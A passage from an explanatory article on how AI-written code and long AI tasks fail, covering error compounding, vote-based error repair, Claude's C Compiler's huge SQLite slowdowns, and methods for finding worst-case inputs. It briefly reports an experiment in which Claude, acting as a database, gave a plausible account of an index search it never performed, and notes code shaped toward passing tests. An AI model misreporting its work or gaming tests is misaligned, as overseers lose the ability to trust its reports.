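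In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism for errors in long repetitive calculations, in which small inaccuracies inside the model accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A curve with two adjustable parameters, one for the noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens, fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on most of the tasks in the paper. Raju and Netrapalli offer this explanation as an alternative to the disputed claim that reasoning collapses on long problems.

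### What thinking changes

The results so far mostly concern models that had to answer without reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because training rewards these models for getting the task right, and because the record kept their earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, so the models started fresh each turn. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results. Shortening the record to the last few turns helped models that did not reason, but this works only if a task never needs older information.

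Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single reply. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed at most six. Developers have since replaced these models, but the scores still show what short tests miss. If pⁿ held exactly, GPT-5's error rate per step would be about 1 in 10,000 and Claude's about 1 in 2,000, and either model would probably get a perfect score on 100 one-step questions.

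In a more recent experiment, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-120b, calculate MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. A per-step accuracy of 99% would give a 14% chance of success. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) had it exactly right, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs on that service never produced a fingerprint, some because the researchers stopped them during development. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

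The model succeeded only when its context included its reasoning from earlier turns. Models in the running-total experiment did well without their old reasoning, but a running total needs only the last answer, while the MD5 calculation requires the model to keep its place in a procedure of 64 rounds. Per-step accuracy therefore depends on the setup as well as the model, and a tester who measures it under one arrangement of the context cannot assume it holds under another.

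### Errors that someone can repair

The main reply to LeCun is that errors need not be permanent. Miranda suggests a model in which the work is always either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability e or, if already off, returns with probability r. In the long run, the two movements must balance, so the share of time spent on track settles at

r / (e + r)

If each step has a 1% chance of taking the work off track, and each step after an error has an even chance of bringing it back, the work is on track 98% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or a million. Without recovery, the chance that the work is still on track after 1,000 steps is close to zero. This assumes that recovery undoes the damage, which is true when a programmer fixes a bug before release but not when an agent has already sent an email to the wrong person.

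How well a model recovers from errors depends on what information it has. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task that required it to number every record. It never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. (With no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% of runs, by a slightly stricter version of the 3/n calculation.) When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the model miscounted in all 20 runs.

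In another experiment, Serval secretly added ten to the count in the model's earlier answer. Without help, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added one correctly at each step, but every total was wrong. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder came from a program that already had the answer, and real tasks rarely come with such a program.

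### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to repair errors without knowing the answer. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁰ chance of getting them all right.

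The researchers had each call to the model handle only one move. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The researchers asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer.

To see how this changes p, suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. In the new sequence, the wrong answer wins by k. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. This holds for every such pair, so voting raises the odds of a right answer to the power k:

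accuracy after voting = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is correct are 999 to 1, and requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of a correct result to almost a billion to one.

| Accuracy of one vote | Error rate with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion | 3 |
| 99% | 1 in 970,000 | 4 |
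| 90% | 1 in 730 | 8 |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes little more than three votes per move at 99.9% accuracy, because the first three votes nearly always agree. At that accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering and had an error rate of about one in a thousand. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

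The formula pⁿ therefore does not set a fixed limit on long tasks, but the method has requirements that are hard to meet. Somebody must know how to divide the task into steps, and the current state must be compact enough to hand over in full. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contains everything needed for the next move. The state of a large program or a negotiation can't be summarized so compactly. The steps must also be small. With 99% accuracy per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 at a block of 1,000 steps would be entirely right, so there would be hardly any correct attempts to vote for. Finally, software must be able to tell when two answers agree, which is hard when the answers are paragraphs of prose rather than moves in a puzzle.

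### Errors that every vote shares

Voting also requires that the samples do not all make the same mistake. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. But the full run contained a few unusually difficult moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced shared errors by discarding badly formatted or very long replies, which were signs that the model had become confused.

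On other tasks, shared errors make the method fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces must change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to 23%. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini never completed it, even with voting.

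Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate to 76% by having the model work out eight moves at a time whenever the votes disagreed, so that a bad move could be recognized by its consequences. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that votes from several models would share fewer errors. Sinha and colleagues had likewise found that voting barely improved the running totals of a model that answered without reasoning.

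A few hard steps are more dangerous for a tester than a uniform error rate with the same average. If a task of 195 moves contains one move that the model always gets wrong, its average accuracy is 99.5%, and pⁿ gives a success rate of about 38%, but every run will fail. A test of 20 moves chosen at random would miss that move about 90% of the time, and repeating the same 20 moves a thousand times would not reveal it.

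## Code that works on small inputs and fails on large ones

Performance failures differ from hidden faults and built-up errors in that every answer is right, but the time or memory needed to produce it grows much faster than it should, as happened with Git's slow backups. The most striking examples in AI-written code come from two large programs of early 2026, a C compiler and a database.

### A compiler built by sixteen agents

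A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI agents wrote one almost unaided. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Most of the human effort went into the tests, because Carlini reasoned that agents left to themselves will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

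The first tests were standard suites of C programs, and the compiler eventually passed 99% of the tests in most of them. The agents then moved on to real projects, such as the SQLite database. The Linux kernel needed a different method, because compiling it is one giant task and all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini had GCC, the standard free C compiler, compile a random majority of the kernel's files and left the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the new compiler's share of the files, and handing more of them back to GCC narrowed it down. Even after the new compiler could handle every file, some pairs of files failed together although each worked without the other.

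These tests check whether results are right. Anthropic's *CCC* (Claude's C Compiler) documents the compiler's own tests, which work the same way. Each test compiles a program, runs it, and compares its printed output and exit code with the expected ones. A compiled program that took a thousand times too long would pass unless it hit a time limit. The documentation does advise people not to use the compiler, and Carlini acknowledged that the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimization turned off.

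### Every file compiled, but the kernel did not link

A few days later, harshanu.space compared the two compilers on identical machines. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files in version 6.9 of the kernel without an error. The build then failed with 40,784 errors at the next stage, linking, which joins the compiled files and fills in the places where one file refers to another. The errors came from faulty entries that CCC had produced in two tables, one that lets the kernel switch parts of its code on and off and one that lets add-on modules find the kernel's functions. An evaluation that scored each file would have given CCC 100%, even though the finished kernel would have scored zero.

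Carlini had reported that CCC can build a kernel that boots on three types of processor. That result and the later comparison's may both be right, because the set-ups differed. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools for the last two stages, and Carlini called CCC's own versions "somewhat buggy". The later comparison used CCC's own assembler for the kernel's C files. In *Claude’s C Compiler vs. GCC*, a thread that unchar1 started on the forum Hacker News, one programmer pointed out that the project's published boot test covered only one of the three processor types. Another objected that the absence of error messages does not prove that the compiled files are correct.

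Both sides agree that CCC needs GCC's help to compile the code that starts up an ordinary PC. CCC's version of this code takes up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. Code that is twice as long as it should be does little harm in most programs, but here it exceeds Linux's limit and the kernel cannot start.

### Three queries out of 42

SQLite was a better test of speed, because the version that CCC compiled did run. The benchmark consists of 42 database operations on one table of 100,000 rows and another of 10,000. SQLite took 10.3 seconds when GCC compiled it without optimization, and two hours and six minutes when CCC compiled it, which is 737 times as long. Individual operations varied enormously:

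| Operation | GCC, unoptimized | CCC | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 |
| group rows and sort the groups | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 |
| update selected rows | 0.016 s | 1.31 s | 82 |
| find rows whose value is in the second table (IN) | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 |
| join two tables and group the result | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 |
| find rows whose value is not in the second table (NOT IN) | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 |

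The overall figure of 737 is misleading, because the NOT IN query alone accounts for about 99% of the processor time. Without that query and the next two slowest, the other 39 operations took roughly 18 seconds in CCC's version and about 9.6 in GCC's, so CCC's took only about twice as long. These figures are approximate because the subtraction mixes processor time with elapsed time. A tester who tried ten of the 42 operations at random would have missed all three of the slowest 43% of the time.

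According to harshanu.space, both versions returned the same results. One Hacker News reader objected that the benchmark script seemed to check only for crashes, so the claim of matching results is weaker than the timings. However, Anthropic lists SQLite among the projects that pass their own tests when CCC compiles them.

Other programs slowed down about as much as the 39 ordinary operations, or somewhat more. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran timed a simulator of a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. CCC's version took 2.76 times as long as GCC's optimized version and slightly less time than GCC's unoptimized version, with identical output. The run had 47 million steps, which was long enough for any overhead that grows through repetition alone to build up.

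Chips and Cheese's satirical *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* reports real measurements of eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of demanding workloads, on three processors. With Claude's compiler, the programs lost a little over 70% of their speed on average, and the least affected lost under 35%. One program crashed every time on an Arm processor.

Short programs revealed even less. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, shbhmrzd tested about a dozen features of the C language and found that CCC's programs nearly always gave the same output as GCC's. The exception was a factorial function that calls itself. It worked for 20 nested calls but crashed at 10 million, because each call occupies memory until the calls inside it have finished. GCC's version also crashed unless it was compiled with GCC's strongest optimization. CCC's programs are likely to run out of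 this memory after fewer nested calls than optimized programs, since they often use more of it for each call. In Gnanasekaran's simulator, one function compiled by CCC set aside 416 bytes, while GCC's optimized version needed 8.

### Why a fourfold overhead cannot explain the slowdown

The published explanation of the 158,129-fold slowdown starts from a real weakness: CCC hardly uses registers, the few storage places that a processor can reach much faster than ordinary memory. levkropp's *LCCC*, which documents a faster version of the compiler, reports that the original considers only about 5% of a program's values for a register. A function with 32 variables gets no registers. In a small test with that many variables, CCC's code was 4.2 times slower than unoptimized GCC code. harshanu.space adds a further factor of two to three because CCC's programs are nearly three times as large and fit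 badly into the processor's fast memory.

The last step in the explanation is that this overhead builds up over a billion iterations, one for each pairing of a row in the first table with a row in the second. But repetition alone does not compound a slowdown, so the stated factors give only between

4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 3 = 12

At twelve times 0.047 seconds, the query would have finished in 0.56 seconds.

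GCC's version cannot have gone through a billion iterations anyway. That would leave

0.047 s / 1,000,000,000 = 0.047 nanoseconds

for each. A processor that runs at five billion cycles a second needs 0.2 nanoseconds for a single cycle, and one iteration takes many instructions.

A database can avoid comparing every pair of rows by first putting the 10,000 values into an *index*, a sorted structure in which each comparison rules out about half of the remaining values. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, the database can find any value, or confirm that it is missing, in at most 14 comparisons. Looking up all 100,000 rows therefore takes at most 1.4 million comparisons. A total time of 0.047 seconds allows 470 nanoseconds per row, which is realistic.

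The two versions of SQLite therefore probably did very different amounts of work. If CCC mistranslated part of SQLite, the program might have reached the same answer by a much slower method. This is an inference from the timings, and at least one Hacker News reader drew it too. The two similar queries in the table support it. When SQLite was compiled with GCC, the NOT IN query took about twice as long as the IN query, but with CCC it took about 480 times as long. If CCC's code were slower everywhere by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed near two.

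The simplest version of this idea is that CCC's SQLite read through the whole list of 10,000 values for each row instead of searching an index. That would multiply the comparisons by about 700. Combined with a general slowdown of 8 to 12 times, it gives a slowdown of at most about 8,600 times, which is still 18 times too small. Spread over a billion iterations, 7,432 seconds is 7.4 microseconds each, yet the same program inserted an entire row in about 1.1 microseconds, so each iteration must have done something slower than comparing two values.

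The published explanation also attributes part of the slowdown to SQLite's main loop, which reads a query's instructions one at a time and decides what to do with each. SQLite's author, quoted in Willison (2024), found that this reading and deciding takes less than 3% of processor time. Even if CCC made that part 100 times slower, a typical query would take only about four times as long.

Nobody seems to have published a confirmed cause. levkropp fixed more than 36 bugs before SQLite worked fully with the faster compiler, although some of those bugs may have come from the new optimizations. Four of levkropp's small benchmark programs now run within 20% of the speed of GCC's optimized code, so the general slowness was fixable, but the published benchmarks do not include the NOT IN query. Someone could settle the question by comparing the steps SQLite carries out under each compiler, or by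 timing the query on tables of several sizes.

Whatever the cause, a small test would probably not have revealed it. If the running time is proportional to the product of the two table sizes, the query would take a millionth as long on tables of 100 and 10 rows, or about 7 milliseconds, which few testers would investigate.

### A database that did not use its index

The other program, also written by an AI system, is a rewrite of SQLite in the programming language Rust. In a benchmark published in March 2026, it was 20,171 times slower than the original at looking up rows by their primary key, the unique number that identifies each row. Such lookups are among the most basic things a database does. The cause is clearer than in the compiler's case because the person who ran the benchmark also read the code. The rewrite contained a B-tree, the kind of index that databases normally use, and a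 sound routine for searching it. But the query planner, the part of a database that decides how to find the requested rows, never called that routine for these lookups, so the program read through the table from the beginning.

The defect was in the connection between the B-tree and the rest of the database, so a test of the B-tree alone would pass. A test of the whole database would also pass if it checked only the answers.

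However, the scan accounts for little of the factor of 20,171. The table had only 100 rows. A search of an index that size takes up to 7 comparisons and a full scan takes 100, so scanning multiplies the number of comparisons by about 14:

20,171 / 14 ≈ 1,440

Most of the remaining factor of 1,440 must come from work that the program repeats for every statement regardless of table size, although slow comparisons may add to it. The absolute times also suggest this. The benchmark's 100 lookups took 0.09 milliseconds in SQLite and 1,815 milliseconds in the rewrite. The rewrite therefore took about 18 milliseconds per lookup, far longer than even a slow program needs to compare a hundred numbers.

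The overhead per statement stays the same as the table grows, but the time spent scanning rises in proportion to the number of rows. The table would need roughly 370,000 rows for scanning alone to slow a lookup by a factor of 20,171, so the benchmark mainly measured a large fixed overhead. If the rewrite had been efficient in every other respect, the same test would have shown a slowdown by a factor of about 14 in an operation that takes a millionth of a second, and the missing index might have gone unnoticed. Separating scan time from overhead requires measurements at several table sizes, along with the other methods for finding such growth.

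Output that describes how a program works is not reliable evidence either. The Build's *ontogeny recapitulates the relcache* discusses an experiment by Jacob Jackson in which Claude acted as a database, answering queries directly, rather than writing one. When asked to create an index and then use it, Claude returned a plausible report of an index search. But the index file was empty, and the log showed that Claude had read the table's pages from start to finish.

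### Programmers make the same mistake

SQLite's own programmers once shipped a similar fault. Their ticket *O(N*N) behavior where it should be O(N)* (2016) concerns a query that counts the rows of one table whose value also appears in a second table. SQLite should have read the second table once and then looked up each value. Instead, it ran the query on the second table in two places, one of them inside the loop over the first table, so with n rows in each table, the work grew with n squared.

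A redundant line in the table's definition triggered the fault. It declared the primary key unique, which every primary key already is, and the extra index this created interfered with the query planner. A developer had introduced the fault on 16 March 2016. A change on 26 July removed it from the development version, but no release included the fix by mid-September, when a user's report led to the ticket. For six months, an ordinary query in one of the world's most widely used databases could take quadratic time, though the ticket contains no reports of wrong counts from it. The developers opened the ticket partly to improve their tests.

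The 2016 fault also suggests a possible explanation for the NOT IN query's running time under CCC. The program may have rebuilt its list of 10,000 values for each of the 100,000 rows, which would mean inserting a value into a sorted list a billion times. This is only a guess, but at 7.4 microseconds per value, it fits the measured time better than a simple scan does.

NOT IN causes trouble in other databases too. CYBERTEC, which specializes in the PostgreSQL database, cut one such query's running time from 45 minutes to 100 milliseconds. The company quotes a warning that these queries can look good in small tests and then slow down by a factor of 100,000 or more. PostgreSQL handles a short list with a fast lookup table, but if the list exceeds the memory limit, PostgreSQL may go through it again for every row.

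The database can't always use a faster method because of how SQL, the language of database queries, handles missing values, which are called nulls. If the list contains a null, the database cannot confirm that any value is absent from the list, because the missing value might be equal to it. A shortcut that ignores this gives wrong answers. pgweekly's *Converting NOT IN Sublinks to Anti-Joins When Safe* (2026) follows PostgreSQL developers as they add a faster method for cases where no null can occur. Ruling out nulls in the data was not enough, because the comparison itself might produce one, so they added a condition on the type of comparison. Programmers choosing between a slow method that is always right and a fast one that is sometimes wrong will usually keep the slow one, and tests that check only answers favor that choice.

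Sometimes the slowdown is sudden. *100x jump in query time with IN operator* (Prinzhorn, 2021) reports an SQLite query that took about half a second with a list of 26,623 numbers and 50 seconds with 26,624. Testing every size up to 26,000 would not have revealed it. *Query performance regression after v3.33.0 (OP_SeekScan?)* reports another query that ran roughly 500 times slower after an upgrade. The user who posted it suspected a new SQLite feature, apparently one meant to speed up searches.

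### Whether AI-written code is different

Running time that grows unexpectedly fast with input size is clearly not peculiar to AI-written code. The teams behind SQLite, PostgreSQL and Git all released software with this problem, and some of the slowdowns are about as large as those in the AI-written programs. These cases cannot show whether AI systems produce such defects more often, because people wrote about them for being so large. A fair comparison would count the defects in similar programs written by people and by AI systems, using the same large inputs for both.

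There are still reasons to expect this problem more often in code from agents. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed CCC's code and was generally impressed. But *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as writing that several design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests" rather than the general solutions a person would build. People also write code to pass tests, but they have to use the program while they work on it, and a query that runs for two hours will annoy them. Carlini found that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. Having each agent run only a fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests saved time but did not make the agent notice a slow program.

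Buyers may also too readily infer from correct output that a program is fast. People who write a database or compiler that passes thousands of tests have usually spent years on it, while users complained about the slow parts. A long record of correct results was therefore a rough sign that the program was fast enough. CCC passed PostgreSQL's 237 regression tests after two weeks of development and without any users, so its correct results were much weaker evidence of its speed.

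Telling an agent to make the code fast may not be enough. Carlini assigned one of the sixteen agents to make the programs CCC compiled efficient, but those programs still ran thousands of times slower on a few queries. That agent had no failing test to work on, because the project's tests passed slow programs if their output was correct.

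## Measuring how cost grows and searching for the worst input

A tester can find out how fast a program's running time grows without reading its code. In a *doubling test*, the tester runs the program on inputs of size n, 2n, 4n and so on, and divides each running time by the one before. If the time is a × nᵇ, where a and b are fixed numbers, each doubling multiplies it by

a(2n)ᵇ / anᵇ = 2ᵇ

A ratio near 2 means the time grows in proportion to n, and a ratio near 4 means it grows with n squared. The tester can also plot the times with logarithmic scales on both axes, where they lie on a straight line of slope b. With quadratic growth, each run takes a quarter as long as the next larger one, so all the smaller runs together add only a third to the time of the largest.

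### When a quadratic cost becomes visible

Real programs rarely follow a single power of n. Suppose that a program spends 10 microseconds on each item in a list and also makes n² comparisons that take a nanosecond each:

T(n) = 10 µs × n + 0.001 µs × n²

| Items | Linear part | Quadratic part | Quadratic share | Ratio when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ms | 0.01 ms | 1% | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 10 ms | 1 ms | 9% | 2.18 |
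| 10,000 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 50% | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 1 s | 10 s | 91% | 3.82 |

At 100 items, the comparisons add 1% to the running time, which is less than the usual variation between two runs of the same program. At 100,000 items, they make the program take 11 seconds instead of one.

The input size at which a test first reveals the problem depends on the kind of test. A test that fails only if the program takes longer than a second will pass every list of up to about 27,000 items. A doubling test reveals the problem on much shorter lists. If each timing can be off by 5%, the ratio of the two timings can be off by about 10%, so the tester needs a ratio above 2.2 to be confident that growth is faster than linear. The program reaches that ratio between 1,100 and 2,200 items, when the longer run takes 27 milliseconds. A tester who counts comparisons instead of timing the whole program needs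 lists of only 100 and 200 items, because the count rises from 10,000 to 40,000, a ratio of exactly 4.

Burnim, Juvekar and Sen (2009), in *WISE*, cite a real case, which Sun reported that year. Java's Jar tool, which packs files into an archive, searched through a list for every file it updated. This quadratic work wasted 75% of the running time when Sun's programmers built one of Java's own library files. If the other 25% was linear, doubling the number of files would have multiplied the time by

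0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5

A large fixed overhead can also hide growth. Doubling the 100-row table in the AI-written database would have given a ratio close to 1, even though each lookup scanned the whole table.

### Fitting a growth rate to every part of a program

Simon Goldsmith, Alex Aiken and Daniel Wilkerson automated this kind of measurement in 2007 with a tool called trend-prof, which counts how many times each basic block (a stretch of instructions without branches) runs. The programmer runs the program on many inputs, whose sizes should span several orders of magnitude, and trend-prof fits a straight line and a power law to each block's counts. The programmer can then rank the blocks by exponent, or by their predicted counts on an input larger than any tested. A draft of their paper, *Empirical Computational Complexity*, gives four reasons for counting rather than timing. The counts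 are exact, they repeat from run to run if the program itself behaves the same way, counting does not distort them, and the method does not rely on special features of a particular processor.

The researchers first tried the tool on selection sort, a sorting method that makes exactly n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n numbers. With arrays of 8 to 4,096 numbers, the fitted curve was 0.45 × n^2.02. With arrays of 256 to 128,000 numbers, it was n²/2, because the smaller term, n/2, no longer distorted the fit.

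The tool also exposed performance bugs in two larger programs. One program, which analyzes C code, had a line that walked to the end of a list each time the program needed the last item. These lists grew roughly with the square root of the input size, so an ordinary profiler, which reports where a single run spends its time, would not have ranked this line high on small or medium inputs. The fitted curve predicted that the line would run more often than any other once the input reached ten million syntax elements. The other program, which checks C++ code, searched a whole set before each insertion. The sets were small in every test, but the curve predicted more than a billion steps for an input of 100 megabytes. The developer agreed that this was a low-priority bug.

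The measured exponent depends on the inputs as well as the program. One block of code in the C compiler GCC ran in proportion to n^4.92, although nothing was wrong with it, because larger source files contained more of the complicated class structures it handles. The exponent also depends on how size is measured. When the researchers measured the input to selection sort in bytes instead of by the count of numbers, the exponent was 1.78, because their larger arrays contained longer numbers. A tester who knew only that result might have wrongly concluded that selection sort scales better than quadratically.

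Power laws also fit some growth rates badly. A good sorting routine makes about n × log n comparisons, and the tool fitted the curve 1.5 × n^1.16 to this growth. For four million items, the curve predicted 68 million comparisons, while the routine made 43 million. The prediction was still close enough to distinguish the routine from a quadratic one, which would make trillions.

In 2012, Emilio Coppa, Camil Demetrescu and Irene Finocchi removed the need to choose a size by hand. Their *input-sensitive profiling* estimates the size of each routine's input from the amount of memory the routine reads. One run of a large program can call the same routine thousands of times on inputs of different sizes, so it can provide enough points for a growth curve.

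### Learning the worst case from small inputs

All these methods measure growth only on the inputs the tester supplies, which may not include the worst ones. Quicksort, for example, picks one item, called the pivot, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. On 100,000 numbers in random order, it makes roughly two million comparisons. If the pivot is always the smallest number left, each split removes only one item, and the total is about five billion. Doubling tests on random lists would not reveal this.

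WISE, the method of Burnim and colleagues, searches for such inputs in three stages:

1. A program explores every possible path through the code for inputs of one item, two items, three items and so on, up to some small size. A path is a particular sequence of yes-or-no branches, and a logic solver determines which paths some input can actually produce.
2. The program looks for a rule about branches that holds on a longest path at every one of these sizes.
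3. For larger inputs, it explores only the paths that obey the rule, and the solver constructs an input that follows the longest of them.

Suppose a program inserts numbers into a sorted list by scanning from the start until it reaches the right place. Three numbers can arrive in six orders, and each order produces a different path through the program. The path is longest when every new number is larger than all the earlier ones, so the rule for finding it is to answer "yes" to "is the new number larger than this item?" whenever possible. With ten numbers there are 3,628,800 paths, but only one follows the rule, and the input that produces it is an increasing sequence.

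On nine standard algorithms, a rule learned from inputs of at most eight items was always good enough. For seven of the nine, it left a single path to explore, and the method produced worst-case inputs of 30 items. Searching a simple binary tree of five items took 13 branches in the worst case and 8.7 on average, compared with 88 and 19 for a tree of 30 items. The ratio of worst case to average grew from 1.5 to 4.6, and it would keep growing because the worst case rises in proportion to the number of items and the average only with its logarithm.

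The first stage is the weak point. For Bellman-Ford, a method of finding shortest routes, exploring every path took a few minutes on networks of four points but had not finished after 24 hours on networks of five. Some rules are also too crude. Merge sort is slowest when it takes items alternately from two lists, but a rule that only favors or forbids a branch cannot express this pattern, and with 15 items it left more than two million paths.

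Burnim and colleagues proved that for every program there is some size beyond which the learned rule is correct. A program has only finitely many branches, so there are finitely many rules, and each wrong rule fails at some size. However, the proof does not identify that size. For example, Java's own quicksort chooses the pivot differently for arrays of more than 40 items, so a rule learned from eight items would describe a method that the program stops using at 41. The researchers removed this switch before their experiment because exploring every path for 40 items was infeasible.

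### Evolving slow inputs

Petsios, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *SlowFuzz*, avoid both the logic solver and the exhaustive first stage. Their tool takes an existing input, changes some of its bytes at random, runs the program and counts the instructions executed. If the new input is costlier than those before it, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes. For a quicksort that uses the first item as its pivot, the paper gives this sequence:

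| Input | Lines executed |
|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 | 37 |
| 1, 5, 3, 7, 9 | 52 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 67 |

The search arrives at a sorted list, the worst case for this version, without any information about pivots.

Ordinary fuzzing tools also change inputs at random, and they usually keep those that reach new code. This helps them find crashes, but a slow input typically runs the same code over and over. In tests on four real-world quicksort routines, this approach never slowed any of them by more than 5%. With inputs of only 64 bytes, SlowFuzz slowed Apple's and OpenBSD's versions by a factor of 3.3, GNU's by 26% and NetBSD's by 9%. It also produced compressed files of at most 250 bytes that the bzip2 program took about 300 times as long to unpack. In 100 sessions with a widely used library for matching text patterns, it generated 78 patterns whose matching time can grow exponentially.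 Harder targets took longer, and after about 40 hours it had found 20 of a possible 64 collisions in a lookup table from the programming language PHP.

A search that selects inputs only by how much total work they cause can get stuck if every small change to an input reduces that total. PerfFuzz, which Caroline Lemieux and colleagues published in 2018, therefore also keeps an input if it makes any one part of the program run more times than any earlier input did, even if the total is lower.

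### Patterns that produce inputs of any size

An input of 64 bytes may be the slowest of its size and still say little about inputs of a megabyte. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity*, search for a rule that generates slow inputs instead of a single slow input. A rule consists of a starting value and an instruction for making it larger. For a quicksort that takes the middle item as its pivot, the tool can start with a list containing only 0 and repeatedly add one number at each end:

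[0], [2, 0, 1], [4, 2, 0, 1, 3], [6, 4, 2, 0, 1, 5], …

The smallest number is always in the middle, so the pivot is always the worst possible one. The tool starts with random rules, scores each by how much computation its inputs require, and combines parts of the best ones. Once the tool finds a good rule, the tester can use it to generate inputs of many sizes and fit a curve to measure how computation grows with input size.

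Wei and colleagues found the known worst case for 16 of 17 textbook algorithms. The pattern for the last one needed network operations that their rule language lacked. WISE could generate inputs of 1,000 items for only three of the nine algorithms from the WISE experiment, while Singularity could do so for all nine. Singularity also found five previously unknown performance bugs in three popular Java libraries, and the developers confirmed all five. Four were operations on collections that took quadratic time where users would expect linear. The fifth was a network algorithm whose running time should grow no faster than n³ but grew as n⁵.

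Even a search for patterns can fail because its test inputs are too small. Singularity missed two of ten Java programs with known weaknesses. One, a text analyzer, accepted attack files of up to 400 kilobytes, but the tool scored its rules on one-kilobyte inputs, and the highest-scoring rule at that size was not the best at full size. Larger inputs would have made every score slower to compute. For the other program, a single one-kilobyte input could take more than three minutes, so the search ran out of time.

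### Growth rates in AI-written code

In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) applied curve fitting to code from language models. Their software takes a Python program, enlarges its inputs separately and together, measures time and memory, and picks the growth rate that fits best, favoring simple ones. They used it to label more than a million human solutions to 3,105 programming problems. They then asked 14 models to solve problems from this set with a stated growth rate, such as time proportional to n × log n.

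The highest score for meeting every requested time growth rate on a problem was 6.5%. This score understates the models' ability, because many of the requests were for a slower solution than the best one. Models tended to return the fast solution anyway, and few users would complain about that. The scores for the fastest known growth rate are more relevant. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra, the best model on this measure, wrote a correct program 80% of the time when it had no speed requirement, and one that was both correct and fast enough 52% of the time when asked for the fastest growth rate. Some of that gap may be measurement error, since the fitted growth rates agreed with a human reviewer's only 84% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models.

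Asking a model how a program's resource use grows is not a reliable substitute for measuring it. In the same study, the best model named the right growth rate for 64% of programs, while always answering "proportional to n" would have scored about 40%. Chambon and colleagues found that a single set of measurement runs, using a tenth of the full computation, reproduced 96.6% of their labels for time.

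Other researchers use AI to write the slow tests. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking a model for a demanding input often produces just a very long one. The paper's tool, WEDGE, finds two similar inputs, one fast and one slow, and shows a model which lines ran more often on the slow one. The model then writes only a condition on variables inside the program, such as "this array is in reverse order", and WEDGE inserts that condition into the code as an extra branch. This steers a fuzzing tool that looks for new branches toward inputs that satisfy the condition. The model's guess about the cause of slowness replaces the rule that WISE learns from small cases.

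Yang and colleagues tested this on 33,020 human-written C++ programs for 154 contest problems. By their measure, the new tests were 84.5% more demanding than existing ones. When an AI system used the new tests as feedback while making its programs faster, the efficiency gain was about 10 percentage points larger than with the standard tests.

### The efficiency benchmarks of 2026

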